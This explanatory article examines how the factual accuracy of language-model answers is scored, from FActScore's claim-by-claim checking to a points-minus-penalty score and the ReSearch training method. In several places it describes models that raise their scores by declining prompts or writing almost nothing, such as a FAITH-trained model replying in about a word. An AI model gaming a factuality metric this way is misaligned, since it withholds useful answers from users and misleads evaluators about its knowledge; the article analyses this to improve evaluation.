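# Why average accuracy is a poor score for language-model answers of different lengths, or for declining to answer

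## How is the factual accuracy of a long answer measured?

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's output is true. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and its text tends to read just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Developers call the false statements hallucinations and count them to compare models. Several training methods now also use the scores as a reward, so how the statements are counted can affect how models write. The usual score for a long answer is the share of its separate statements that a trusted source confirms, averaged over many answers. Researchers call this score factual precision, and a plainer name for it is average accuracy.

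Short answers are simpler to grade. If a question asks for the year of a treaty, a grader compares the reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" means that the model declined, either by saying it does not know or by otherwise giving no answer.

A single mark of right or wrong doesn't suit a biography, which is rarely all one or the other. Most current practice descends from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which studied biographies written by ChatGPT. Their sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed confirmed and unconfirmed information. If every statement must be true for a biography to pass, one wrong date makes it fail. *FACTSCORE* gives the example of two answers, one with two thirds of its statements confirmed and the other with a tenth, that would both score zero under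 this rule. A middle label such as "partly supported" is not much better, since annotators have to decide how much support counts as partial and may well disagree.

### From answer to score

Min and colleagues' solution, FActScore, was to grade units smaller than a sentence. An evaluator first collects prompts and has the model answer each one. In the original study, every prompt was "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name.

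A second language model then splits each answer into claims. A claim, which many papers call an atomic fact, is a short statement that carries one piece of information. For example, one sentence in an answer about Ylona Garcia named three television programs in which she had appeared, and it yielded eight claims. One was that she had appeared in various television shows, and another spelled out the initials of the program *ASAP*. The other six were that she had appeared in each of the three programs and that each was a television show.

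There is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. When human annotators reviewed the machine's claims for the original study, they divided some further in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%. Later splitters also define a claim more narrowly. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the splitter to keep specific statements about the world that someone could in principle check, and to skip advice such as "You should verify this". These choices affect the score. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which the way of splitting affected the verdicts, sometimes for the worse.

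To check each claim, the automated version of FActScore then fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. Its successors mostly search the web instead. According to the summary in *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE has a language model issue search queries for each fact, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and VeriFastScore and FaStFact are attempts to do the same work faster.

A language model then compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim "supported" if the chosen source confirms it. The label is "unsupported" if the source either contradicts the claim or does not mention it, so a true claim that the source omits gets the same label as a false one. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and checked them against the whole web. They found support for three.

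What remains is arithmetic. If an answer contains T claims and S of them are supported, its accuracy is S/T. Wikipedia confirmed four of the eight claims about Garcia, so that sentence on its own would score 0.5. The score of a model M is the mean over prompts:

FActScore(M) = E[ S/T | M responds ]

E stands for the average. The condition after the bar restricts it to prompts that the model responded to, so it excludes prompts the model declined. Every answer has the same weight, however many claims it contains.

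Other evaluators handle empty answers differently, and the choice can determine the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave zero to any answer without claims. One model they tested had learned to reply in a word or so. On a set of general instructions, its answers averaged about a tenth of a claim each, and it scored 0.101. Excluding the empty answers raises the score for the same text to 0.781.

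Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates:

- Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
- Every claim has equal weight.
- Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. Two annotators labeled the same answers for a tenth of the data and agreed on about nine claims in ten. Roughly 70% of the disagreements came from debatable claims, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page says he was, but he commercialized the metal detector and did not invent it. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself, for example by giving two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. The assumption that all claims have equal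 weight is more a decision than an observation. The claim that *ASAP* is a television show counts as much as the claim that Garcia appeared in it.

### The first results

For the human evaluation, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, spread across four world regions and five levels of fame. They tested OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, as well as PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Annotators corrected the list of claims, and others labeled each claim, at a cost of about $4 per answer.

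| Model | FActScore (%) | Prompts answered (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 99.5 | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 85.8 | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 90.7 | 40.8 |

These figures date from 2023 and describe models that are now outdated, but they still show how the score behaves. For example, the condition "M responds" excludes declined prompts from the average. If those prompts counted as zero instead, ChatGPT would fall from 58.3 to 50.0 and PerplexityAI from 71.5 to 64.9, while InstructGPT, which almost never declined, would lose 0.2 points.

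PerplexityAI's low score surprised the authors, since a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would score 100. The score was low partly because it counts claims with a third label, "irrelevant", as failures. Annotators gave this label to claims that had nothing to do with the prompt or that elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. PerplexityAI had more irrelevant claims than unsupported ones, because it often copied search results about something else. In one example from the annotated data, a request for a biography of John Estes produced a description of an actor named William Estes.

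Because human labeling is slow and expensive, the paper also introduces an automated version. Its score came within two percentage points of the human score for each of the three models, if the evaluator picked the right variant of the checker for that model. These scores are averages, so they can be close even when the checker misjudges individual claims, because wrongly accepted claims can offset wrongly rejected ones.

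They then ran it on 6,500 biographies of 500 more people, written by 12 models and by humans. The two recommended checkers ranked the writers almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but GPT-4 scored 73.1 with one and 59.9 with the other. A FActScore is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it.

### Declining, short answers and the gamma setting

Min and colleagues warned that a model may score higher by declining too often or writing fewer facts, neither of which is desirable. In their own data, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, had similar scores with the first checker (39.7 and 38.9), but Alpaca wrote 17.4 claims per answer and Vicuna 45.6. The researchers recommended publishing the score together with the rate of declining and the average number of claims. They left recall, the share of the facts an answer should include that it actually includes,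 to later work. *Beyond Precision* (2026) is one of the papers that now measure recall as well as accuracy.

The software has a partial remedy that the formula above lacks. In the released code, Min (2023) multiplies each answer's S/T by a length penalty with one setting, gamma (γ), which is 10 by default:

penalty = 1 if T > γ, and exp(1 − γ/T) if T ≤ γ

At ten claims the penalty is 1, so the score doesn't change. An answer with eight claims keeps 78% of its score, and one with five keeps 37%. An answer with a single true claim scores about 0.0001 instead of 1. In the notes that accompany the *FActScore* software package, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) equate ten claims with roughly two sentences, and add that the penalty usually doesn't change how systems rank unless one of them always writes overly short answers. Setting gamma to 0 turns the penalty off, and by default the program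 prints the score both with and without it.

The penalty therefore affects only very short answers. Above ten claims it is constant, so an answer with 11 claims gets the same factor as one with 1,000. Declined answers are not penalized either, because the code removes them, along with answers in which the splitter finds no claims, before it computes any penalty. This creates an odd incentive to decline rather than make a single true claim, which would score almost zero and lower the average.

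The method for detecting that a model has declined to answer is itself crude. The detector is off by default, and the general-purpose version flags only answers that open with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more".

### What average accuracy is good for

Labelling every claim lets an evaluator see where a model goes wrong, which a single score for the whole text would hide. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure. For all three models, claims late in an answer were markedly less accurate than early ones. They suggest this is because writers tend to put widely repeated facts such as nationality and profession first, and because an early mistake leads to later ones. Of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they read, a third contradicted Wikipedia on a specific word or number, such as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira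 became an American citizen.

The level of the score is less trustworthy than the pattern. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for models that answer at length, and the ranking of the models changed. In a human audit of 300 claims, where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its scores are more likely to be too low than too high. A gap of a few points between two models is meaningful only if both were scored with the same claim splitter, evidence source and checker, and it may not be meaningful even then.

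Large developers use the procedure anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes having one of the company's models list the claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt. Further copies of that model then check the claims in batches of ten by browsing the web, and mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports the percentage of claims with an error, now alongside the percentage of answers with at least one. For the company's next model, the main hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only figures per answer, which measure whether the answer contained any error and whether it repeated the specific error that a user had flagged. Length also affects the percentage of answers with any error, since a longer answer has more chances to contain one.

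The other main use is comparing models, which works best when their answers are similar in length. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 release, gives the number of correct claims per answer next to the error rate. GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5% of its claims wrong, against 12.7% for its predecessor o3, and the two made nearly the same number of correct claims, 7.2 and 7.7. The newer model was clearly more accurate on that test, even allowing for a grader that agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. The comparison is less clear for the faster version of GPT-5. Its error rate was 9.6%, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims, 5.9 against 6.8, so the error rates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from knowing more and how much from writing less.

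## Why does average accuracy misrank long answers of different lengths?

Suppose a model is asked for a biography of a little-known chemist and could give any of five answers. The table shows how many claims each answer makes and how many are true. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the checker never errs, so a claim is supported exactly when it is true.

| Answer | Claims (T) | True claims (S) | False claims | Average accuracy (S/T) |
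|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.8 |
| D (declines) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| E | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Average accuracy ranks A first, B second and C third. Answer A might be the single sentence "She was a chemist", which the person asking probably knew already. Answer B has eight more true claims and one error, and most people who want a biography would prefer it. Preferring A makes sense only for someone who thinks that one false claim does more harm than eight true ones do good.

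B and C are harder to compare, because C has 23 more true claims than B but also seven more false ones. C is better for a journalist collecting leads who will check everything before using it, while B is better for someone who will paste the text into an obituary unchecked. Average accuracy ranks B higher in both cases because it measures only the fraction of claims that are true, not the number of claims.

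Average accuracy also doesn't measure the number of errors. E scores 0, as would any answer containing only false claims, whether it had one or a thousand. An answer with four true claims out of five ties with C at 0.8, although it contains one error and C contains eight. For this reason, *LoGU* (2024), which studies how models express uncertainty in long answers, reports the number of false claims alongside accuracy.

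Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* that average accuracy gives a model the same score for one true claim as for 1,000. They add that it works well for answers of the same length. If two answers make the same number of claims, the one with more true claims also has fewer false ones, so any sensible score will rank them the same way. Average accuracy can mislead only when the number of claims differs.

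Real models produce ties like this. In Piché and colleagues' biography experiment, two versions of the same small model both reached an accuracy of 0.91, but one made 7.34 claims per prompt and the other 1.81, mostly because the first declined 50% of the prompts and the second 85%. GPT-4 and ChatGPT are also nearly tied in the 2023 results that Min and colleagues published with their software. GPT-4 scored 73.1 to ChatGPT's 71.6 with one checker, and 59.9 to 60.4 with the other. But GPT-4 made 60.8 claims per answer and ChatGPT 37.0. By the first checker's scores, GPT-4 made roughly 44 supported and 16 unsupported claims per answer, while ChatGPT made roughly 26 and 11.

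Answers longer than A can also leave out something important. Min and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England that has high accuracy but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

### A standard that moves with the answer

A short calculation shows what the average encourages. Suppose an answer has T claims, of which S are true, and the model could add one more claim that is true with probability p. The expected number of true claims becomes S + p and the total becomes T + 1, so the expected accuracy changes by

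(S + p)/(T + 1) − S/T = (p − S/T)/(T + 1)

Since T + 1 is positive, the sign depends only on p − S/T. The extra claim raises the expected score if p is higher than the answer's current accuracy, and lowers it if p is lower.

The result holds even though S is unknown while the model is writing. If each claim has its own probability of being true, the expected accuracy of the answer is the plain average of those probabilities, whether or not the claims are independent. A new claim raises that average only if it is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average.

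Whether adding a claim raises an answer's expected accuracy therefore depends partly on the answer's other claims. If nine out of ten claims in an answer are true, adding a claim with an 85% chance of being true lowers the expected accuracy from 0.900 to 0.895, although most readers would want to have that claim. If three out of ten are true, adding a claim with a 40% chance of being true raises the expected accuracy from 0.300 to 0.309, even though the claim is probably false.

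Here is what happens when the same 85% claim goes into each of the answers that already has some claims:

| Answer | Accuracy before | Expected accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 of 1 true) | 1.000 | 0.925 | −0.075 |
| B (9 of 10) | 0.900 | 0.895 | −0.005 |
| C (32 of 40) | 0.800 | 0.801 | +0.001 |
| E (0 of 10) | 0.000 | 0.077 | +0.077 |

A's score is already at the maximum, so no added claim can raise it, while any claim with a chance of being true raises E's expected score. An added claim also changes the score less as the answer gets longer, because of the T + 1 in the denominator. A model that has written one sure claim can therefore lose a lot by adding another, while a model that has written 40 claims can lose or gain only a little.

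Writing more can also raise the score. Adding 40 claims that nobody could doubt, such as that chemists study substances, would give C 72 true claims out of 80. That matches B's 0.9, with all eight errors still in place. Average accuracy therefore favors claims that are surer than the rest of the answer, not short answers as such. Short answers usually score higher because models run out of sure claims that are worth making.

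### Evidence from answers of different lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Their evaluator checks each claim against Wikipedia and, if Wikipedia doesn't support it, against Google search results. The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 70% for FActScore.

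Accuracy was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. It fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%, for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

The additional claims were still mostly true. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, the claims in the extra 400 words of the longest biographies must have been about 89.5% accurate to bring the total down to 90.5%. This is a rough estimate, because the model wrote each biography afresh rather than extending the short ones. On the same assumption, the longest biographies contained nearly five times as many true claims as the shortest, and more than eight times as many false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader, but it always lowers average accuracy.

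Zhao and colleagues also tested whether accuracy falls because early mistakes lead to later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested for errors late in an answer. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of around 0.1), but the link didn't extend beyond that next claim. The researchers also planted errors in opening sentences, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate with the planted errors and 90.8% without them.

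Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about a single topic than when it covered several. The amount of earlier text the model had to take into account did not, by itself, affect the accuracy of new text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the fall comes from what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to use less reliable details.

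Under those conditions the moving standard penalizes nearly all additional detail. Each new claim tends to be a little less certain than the average of the earlier ones, so it lowers the score even if it is very probably true. In the experiment, the same model's score on biographies changed by four points when only the word limit changed, so a four-point gap between two models that write at different lengths may be weak evidence of what either one knows.

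### The best expected score comes from a single claim

The calculation works in reverse too. Deleting a claim raises an answer's expected accuracy whenever that claim is less likely to be true than the answer's claims are on average. Suppose a model has five claims available, with a 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% chance of being true, and it always keeps the surest ones:

| Claims kept | Expected accuracy | Expected true claims | Expected false claims |
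|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.910 | 3.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 4.24 | 0.76 |

An answer has the highest expected accuracy when it keeps only the surest claim. This holds for any set of claims, because expected accuracy is the average of the claims' probabilities of being correct, and an average cannot be higher than its largest member. A longer answer can at best tie, and only if every claim in it is as certain as the surest one.

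Short answers also outscore long ones more often by chance, even when their claims are no more likely to be true. Suppose every claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. A one-claim answer and a ten-claim answer then have the same expected accuracy, 90%, but the ten claims will all be true only 35% of the time. In a direct comparison, the one-claim answer scores higher 59% of the time, ties 31% of the time and scores lower 10% of the time.

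That is a problem for any method that picks the better of two answers by S/T. One example is FLAME, which Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce. For prompts that ask for facts, it ranks a model's own answers by S/T and uses the ranking as training data.

The length penalty in Min's released code prevents the most extreme outcome by cutting A's score almost to zero, which puts B first. But the penalty doesn't apply to answers with ten or more claims, so adding claims beyond the ten surest still cannot raise the expected score.

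### Answers with no claims

Answer D contains no claims, so its accuracy is 0/0, which is undefined. Anyone who averages over many prompts has to decide what to do with such answers, and each of the three obvious options has something to be said for it:

- Leave the answer out of the average, because it contains nothing to measure.
- Score it 0, because the user learned nothing.
- Score it 1, because it contains no false claims.

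General-purpose software lets users choose how to score undefined cases. For example, the *precision_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, returns 0 with a warning by default, but users can set it to return 1 or to exclude these cases from an average.

To compare the options, suppose that one model gave A, B, C, D and E as its answers to five different prompts. The third column below shows its average if it had also declined to answer instead of writing E, which contains ten false claims.

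| Rule for empty answers | Model's average | Average if it declines instead of writing E | How to get the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.675 | 0.900 | Answer only the prompts it is surest about |
| Score 0 | 0.540 | 0.540 | Never decline, and guess if necessary |
| Score 1 | 0.740 | 0.940 | Decline everything |

Leaving empty answers out of the average brings back the moving standard, this time for whole answers. Declining raises the average whenever the answer would have been less accurate than the average of the model's other answers. Most people would welcome a refusal in place of E. But if the model then declined the prompt for C as well, its average would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and the user would lose 32 true claims.

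If empty answers score 0, an answer made up of ten fabrications gets the same score as an honest "I don't know", and a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Scoring empty answers 1 is the easiest option to exploit, because no answer can score higher than a refusal.

Counting declined prompts as 1 instead of 0 can raise a model's score considerably, even if the model isn't exploiting the metric. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, it would raise ChatGPT's score from 50.0 to 64.2.

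In the study by Amatya and colleagues, one model appears to come last or first depending on how empty answers are treated. They trained five versions of one open model, each with a different method meant to improve factuality, and tested all six models on Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for facts. The version trained with FAITH is the model mentioned earlier that replies in about a word. With its empty answers scored 0, it came last at 0.101, while the original model and the other four versions scored between 0.582 and 0.624. With its empty answers left out, its score rises to 0.781.

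Amatya and colleagues don't report the other models' scores under that second rule, but FAITH would almost certainly come first. The previous leader could reach 0.781 only if a fifth of its answers were empty, which is unlikely for a model that averaged 25 claims per answer. Dividing 0.101 by 0.781 gives 0.13, so FAITH's higher score is based on only about 32 of its 248 answers, and the rest contained no claims.

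Scoring empty answers 0 does not reliably stop average accuracy from favoring a model that says very little. Amatya and colleagues used that rule on biographies, and FAITH still had the highest accuracy, 0.374 against 0.351 for the original model, though the difference was not statistically significant. FAITH averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, while the original model averaged 12.0.

### Averaging over answers or over claims

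The score also depends on whether we average over answers or over claims. Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a single true claim and the other with 99 claims, of which 49 are true. Averaging the two answers' accuracies gives (1.00 + 0.49)/2, or about 0.75. Pooling all the claims gives 50 true claims out of 100, or 0.50.

The mean describes the accuracy of the answer to a typical prompt, while pooled accuracy is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is true. The mean is more useful to a person who asks a single question, and pooled accuracy is more useful to a company that fills a database with facts from thousands of answers. In the example, the mean gives one claim as much weight as the other 99 together.

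FActScore is a mean over answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training models to be more factual, also calculates precision for each answer and then averages the results. Not every paper is this explicit, and a reader who sees only "precision: 0.75" can't tell whether it was calculated this way.

The two can rank models differently. For the biographies in Amatya and colleagues' study, dividing the average number of supported claims by the average number of claims gives the pooled accuracy:

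| Model | Mean of per-answer accuracies | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.351 | 0.43 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.45 |

The original model has a slightly higher mean than FLAME but a slightly lower pooled figure. Both models' pooled figures are higher than their means, which can only happen if answers with more claims tended to be more accurate. Part of the reason may be that empty answers lower the mean but don't affect the pooled figure. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who compared longer and shorter answers about the same people. Across different people, a model may write more about the ones it knows well.

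Pooling removes the need for a special rule for empty answers, because they add nothing to either total, but it doesn't fix the ranking. The same algebra applies with the totals for the whole test in place of S and T, so an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the model's claims are overall. A model that made one true claim and declined all the other prompts would score 1.

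### What can be said for the average

Average accuracy has some advantages over a score that counts claims. It has no setting that an evaluator could adjust until a favored model wins. It always lies between 0 and 1, so one enormous answer cannot dominate the results. It also depends less on how finely the splitter divides the text, which is useful because there is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. If a splitter cut every claim into two with the same verdict, S and T would both double and S/T would stay the same, but a count of true claims would double.

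Evaluators can also publish the average alongside the rate of declining and the number of claims per answer, as Min and colleagues recommend. Readers could then see that A is not the best biography. If one model is more accurate than another, writes more claims and declines less often, the comparison is easy. Evaluators can also reduce the problem by asking every model for the same number of words.

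These measures are often enough for comparing finished models, but they don't help when they give different rankings. B is more accurate than C, but C has four times as many claims, so a reader who sees both numbers must still decide how many true claims are worth one error. They also don't help in training, where the algorithm usually needs a single number to decide which of two answers is better.

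Average accuracy has no setting for how heavily to penalize errors, but it still penalizes them, by an amount that nobody chose and that changes from one answer to the next. When an answer is 90% accurate, it takes nine more true claims to offset one more false claim. At 80% it takes four, and at 30% it takes less than half of one. At 100%, no number of true claims is enough. Piché and colleagues propose fixing the penalty in advance, at the same level for every claim in every answer.

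## What changes when true claims earn points and false claims cost them?

Under the score that Piché and colleagues propose, each true claim earns 1 point, each false claim costs λ points, and declining scores 0. An answer with T claims, of which S are true, gets

score = S − λ(T − S)

λ (lambda) is the error penalty. Few people could say offhand how many true statements make up for a false one, so Piché and colleagues work out λ from a different number, the target accuracy ρ* (rho star). This is the accuracy at which answering and declining are worth the same. An answer exactly on target has ρ*T true claims and (1 − ρ*)T false ones, and its score must be 0:

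ρ*T − λ(1 − ρ*)T = 0, so λ = ρ*/(1 − ρ*)

With a target of 0.5, λ is 1, and one true claim offsets one false claim. With a target of 0.8, it takes four true claims to offset a false one, and with 0.9 it takes nine. The evaluator chooses this exchange rate, and it holds for every answer, unlike the rate implied by average accuracy.

The formula for λ also works for short answers, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applies it to whole questions.

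The score can also be written in terms of accuracy. Collecting the S terms gives (1 + λ)S − λT, and since 1 + λ equals 1/(1 − ρ*), this becomes

score = T(S/T − ρ*)/(1 − ρ*)

This score is the number of claims times the margin by which accuracy exceeds the target, divided by a constant. Of two answers with the same number of claims, the more accurate one scores higher, as it does with average accuracy. Of two answers with the same accuracy, the longer one scores higher if that accuracy is above the target and lower if it is below. An answer with no claims scores 0 without a special rule.

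### The five answers again

Here are the five biographies of the chemist at three different targets:

| Answer | Average accuracy | ρ* = 0.5 (λ = 1) | ρ* = 0.8 (λ = 4) | ρ* = 0.9 (λ = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 true, 0 false) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (9 true, 1 false) | 0.9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| C (32 true, 8 false) | 0.8 | 24 | 0 | −40 |
| D (declines) | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (0 true, 10 false) | 0 | −10 | −40 | −90 |

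C has 23 more true claims than B and seven more false ones, so C scores highest as long as λ is below 23/7, or about 3.3, which corresponds to a target of about 0.77. B then scores highest until λ reaches 8, a target of about 0.89, and above that A scores highest. The journalist who will check every lead could choose a target of 0.5 and get C, while someone pasting the text into an obituary could choose 0.8 and get B.

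E now scores below D at every target above 0, and a long fabrication scores lower than a short one. Average accuracy couldn't distinguish either pair.

The ranking still depends on a judgment about how bad errors are, but that judgment is now a number, the target, that readers can see and dispute. The formula doesn't determine the target, so an evaluator could choose one after seeing which favors a particular model. Fixing the target in advance or publishing scores at several targets helps guard against this.

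### Which claims are worth including

If a model adds a claim that is true with probability p, its expected score changes by

p − λ(1 − p) = (p − ρ*)/(1 − ρ*)

Unlike the corresponding formula for average accuracy, this one does not depend on the rest of the answer. With a target of 0.8, adding a claim with an 85% chance of being true raises the expected score of A, B, C or E by 0.25 points. With a target of 0.9, it lowers each expected score by 0.5 points.

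The best policy is therefore to include every claim whose probability of being true is above ρ* and leave out every claim below it. For the model with five available claims (99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% likely to be true), the expected scores are:

| Claims kept, surest first | ρ* = 0.5 | ρ* = 0.8 | ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
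| 4 | 3.28 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 1.20 | −2.60 |

An answer with only the surest claim no longer scores best. With a target of 0.5, the model should make all five claims. With a target of 0.8, it should make the first three, and adding the fourth doesn't change the expected score because its probability of being true is exactly 0.8.

Piché and colleagues write that the score encourages a model to decline when the expected accuracy of its answer is below the target. This is right if the model must give the whole answer or none, but a model that can edit its answer can score higher by dropping some claims. Suppose an answer has two claims that are each 95% likely to be true and eight that are each 50% likely. Its expected accuracy is 0.59, so with a target of 0.8 the whole answer has an expected score of −10.5. Declining scores 0, but keeping only the two likely claims has an expected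 score of 1.5. Dropping claims can also help when an answer's expected accuracy is above the target. The five claims in the table have an expected accuracy of 0.848, and dropping the last one raises the expected score from 1.20 to 2.20.

"Target accuracy" is a slightly misleading name, because ρ* is the minimum probability for each claim. A model that follows the best policy will usually be more accurate than the target. In the example, the minimum is 0.8, and the three claims that meet it have an average probability of 0.947.

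### How ReSearch trains a model on this score

To follow this policy, a model needs to know how likely each of its claims is to be true. Piché and colleagues' training procedure, ReSearch, estimates this from the model's own answers, without consulting any outside source. For biographies, with a target of 0.5, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 biographies of the same person, each up to four sentences long.
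2. The model splits them into claims. For each claim, it reads a random selection of sentences from its own biographies and estimates from 0 to 100 how probable the claim is. The procedure averages several such estimates. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it makes up.
3. The procedure puts the claims with a probability above the target into a new prompt, which asks for a biography that includes them. The model writes another 16 biographies, and after one more round there are 48.
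4. The procedure adds a refusal to the pool, with a score of 0. It gives each biography an expected score based on the estimated probabilities, so the refusal comes first if every biography has a negative score.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the results.

The experiments used three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the best answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method, uses the scores of all the answers.

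For comparison, the researchers used the same three kinds of fine-tuning to train control models on data from a simpler search. This search generated 48 biographies in a single round and ranked them by average accuracy, preferring a refusal if the expected accuracy was below 50%.

The people came from across Wikipedia, and many were very obscure. The researchers used 7,000 for training and 800 for the final test. To judge the claims in the test, they gave a larger model, Llama 2 70B, each person's Wikipedia article.

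### Results on biographies

These are the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The claims column counts declined prompts as zero claims.

| Version | Accuracy | Claims per prompt | Declined | Score (ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch, RLOO | 0.91 | 7.34 | 50% | 6.24 |
| ReSearch, DPO | 0.86 | 6.14 | 52% | 4.65 |
| ReSearch, SFT | 0.90 | 3.87 | 73% | 3.12 |
| Control, DPO | 0.81 | 4.57 | 67% | 3.04 |
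| Control, SFT | 0.74 | 4.76 | 67% | 2.61 |
| Control, RLOO | 0.91 | 1.81 | 85% | 1.50 |
| Original, told not to answer if unsure | 0.48 | 11.89 | 11% | −0.34 |
| Original | 0.45 | 13.50 | 1% | −1.14 |

The two RLOO versions tied on accuracy at 0.91, but on the new score the ReSearch version gets 6.24 and the control gets 1.50. With a target of 0.5, the score is true claims minus false claims, so we can work out both counts from the table. The ReSearch version made about 6.8 true claims and 0.55 false ones per prompt, and the control made about 1.7 and 0.15. The ReSearch version would stay ahead at any target up to about 0.93, so its lead doesn't depend on the lenient target of 0.5.

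The ranking in another comparison depends more on the target. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model told not to answer if unsure, was only 60% accurate on biographies but made 13.12 claims per prompt and scored 2.86. The smaller Mistral 7B, after ReSearch and SFT, was 85% accurate but declined 82% of prompts and scored 1.47. Mixtral therefore leads on the new score despite its much lower average accuracy. But it made about 8.0 true and 5.1 false claims per prompt, against 1.75 and 0.28 for Mistral, so it loses that lead once the target exceeds about 0.56. With a target of 0.8, Mixtral would score about −12.5 and Mistral about 0.6.

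It is hard to say how much of ReSearch's advantage comes from the new score, because the control both used a different objective and lacked the rounds of rewriting. With SFT and DPO, the control was less accurate than ReSearch even though its search maximized average accuracy, which suggests that ReSearch's better search explains part of the gap. Piché and colleagues also compared the two objectives in a separate ablation and report that the new score did better.

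Piché and colleagues also tested some of these models on the 183 people from the original FActScore study. The ReSearch models scored 93.0 with SFT and 87.6 with DPO, while two earlier methods for the same base model had scored 36.8 and 46.7. They attribute the increase partly to FActScore, which does not measure recall and so gives higher scores to models that decline when unsure. The DPO control, which never used the new score, reached 85.8.

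### Changing the target

If the score works as intended, changing the target ρ* should change how cautious the model is. Piché and colleagues tried targets from 0.1 to 0.8 on biographies. The claims columns here leave out prompts the model declined to answer.

| Target | Llama 2: declined | Accuracy | Claims | Mistral: declined | Accuracy | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.61 | 15.8 | 1% | 0.45 | 17.6 |
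| 0.3 | 9% | 0.69 | 15.0 | 4% | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.78 | 13.2 | 35% | 0.78 | 9.2 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.87 | 8.5 | 63% | 0.85 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.85 | 5.2 | 78% | 0.89 | 5.0 |

Both models declined more often and made fewer claims as the target rose. Accuracy rose too, except that Llama 2 was slightly less accurate at 0.8 than at 0.7. Piché and colleagues note that Llama 2 is poorly calibrated at targets above 0.7, meaning that its estimated probabilities don't match how often its claims are true. The rule of keeping every claim with an estimated probability above ρ* depends on those estimates. If a claim's estimated probability is 90% but the real figure is 60%, the model will include the claim at a target of 0.8 and lose one point on average.

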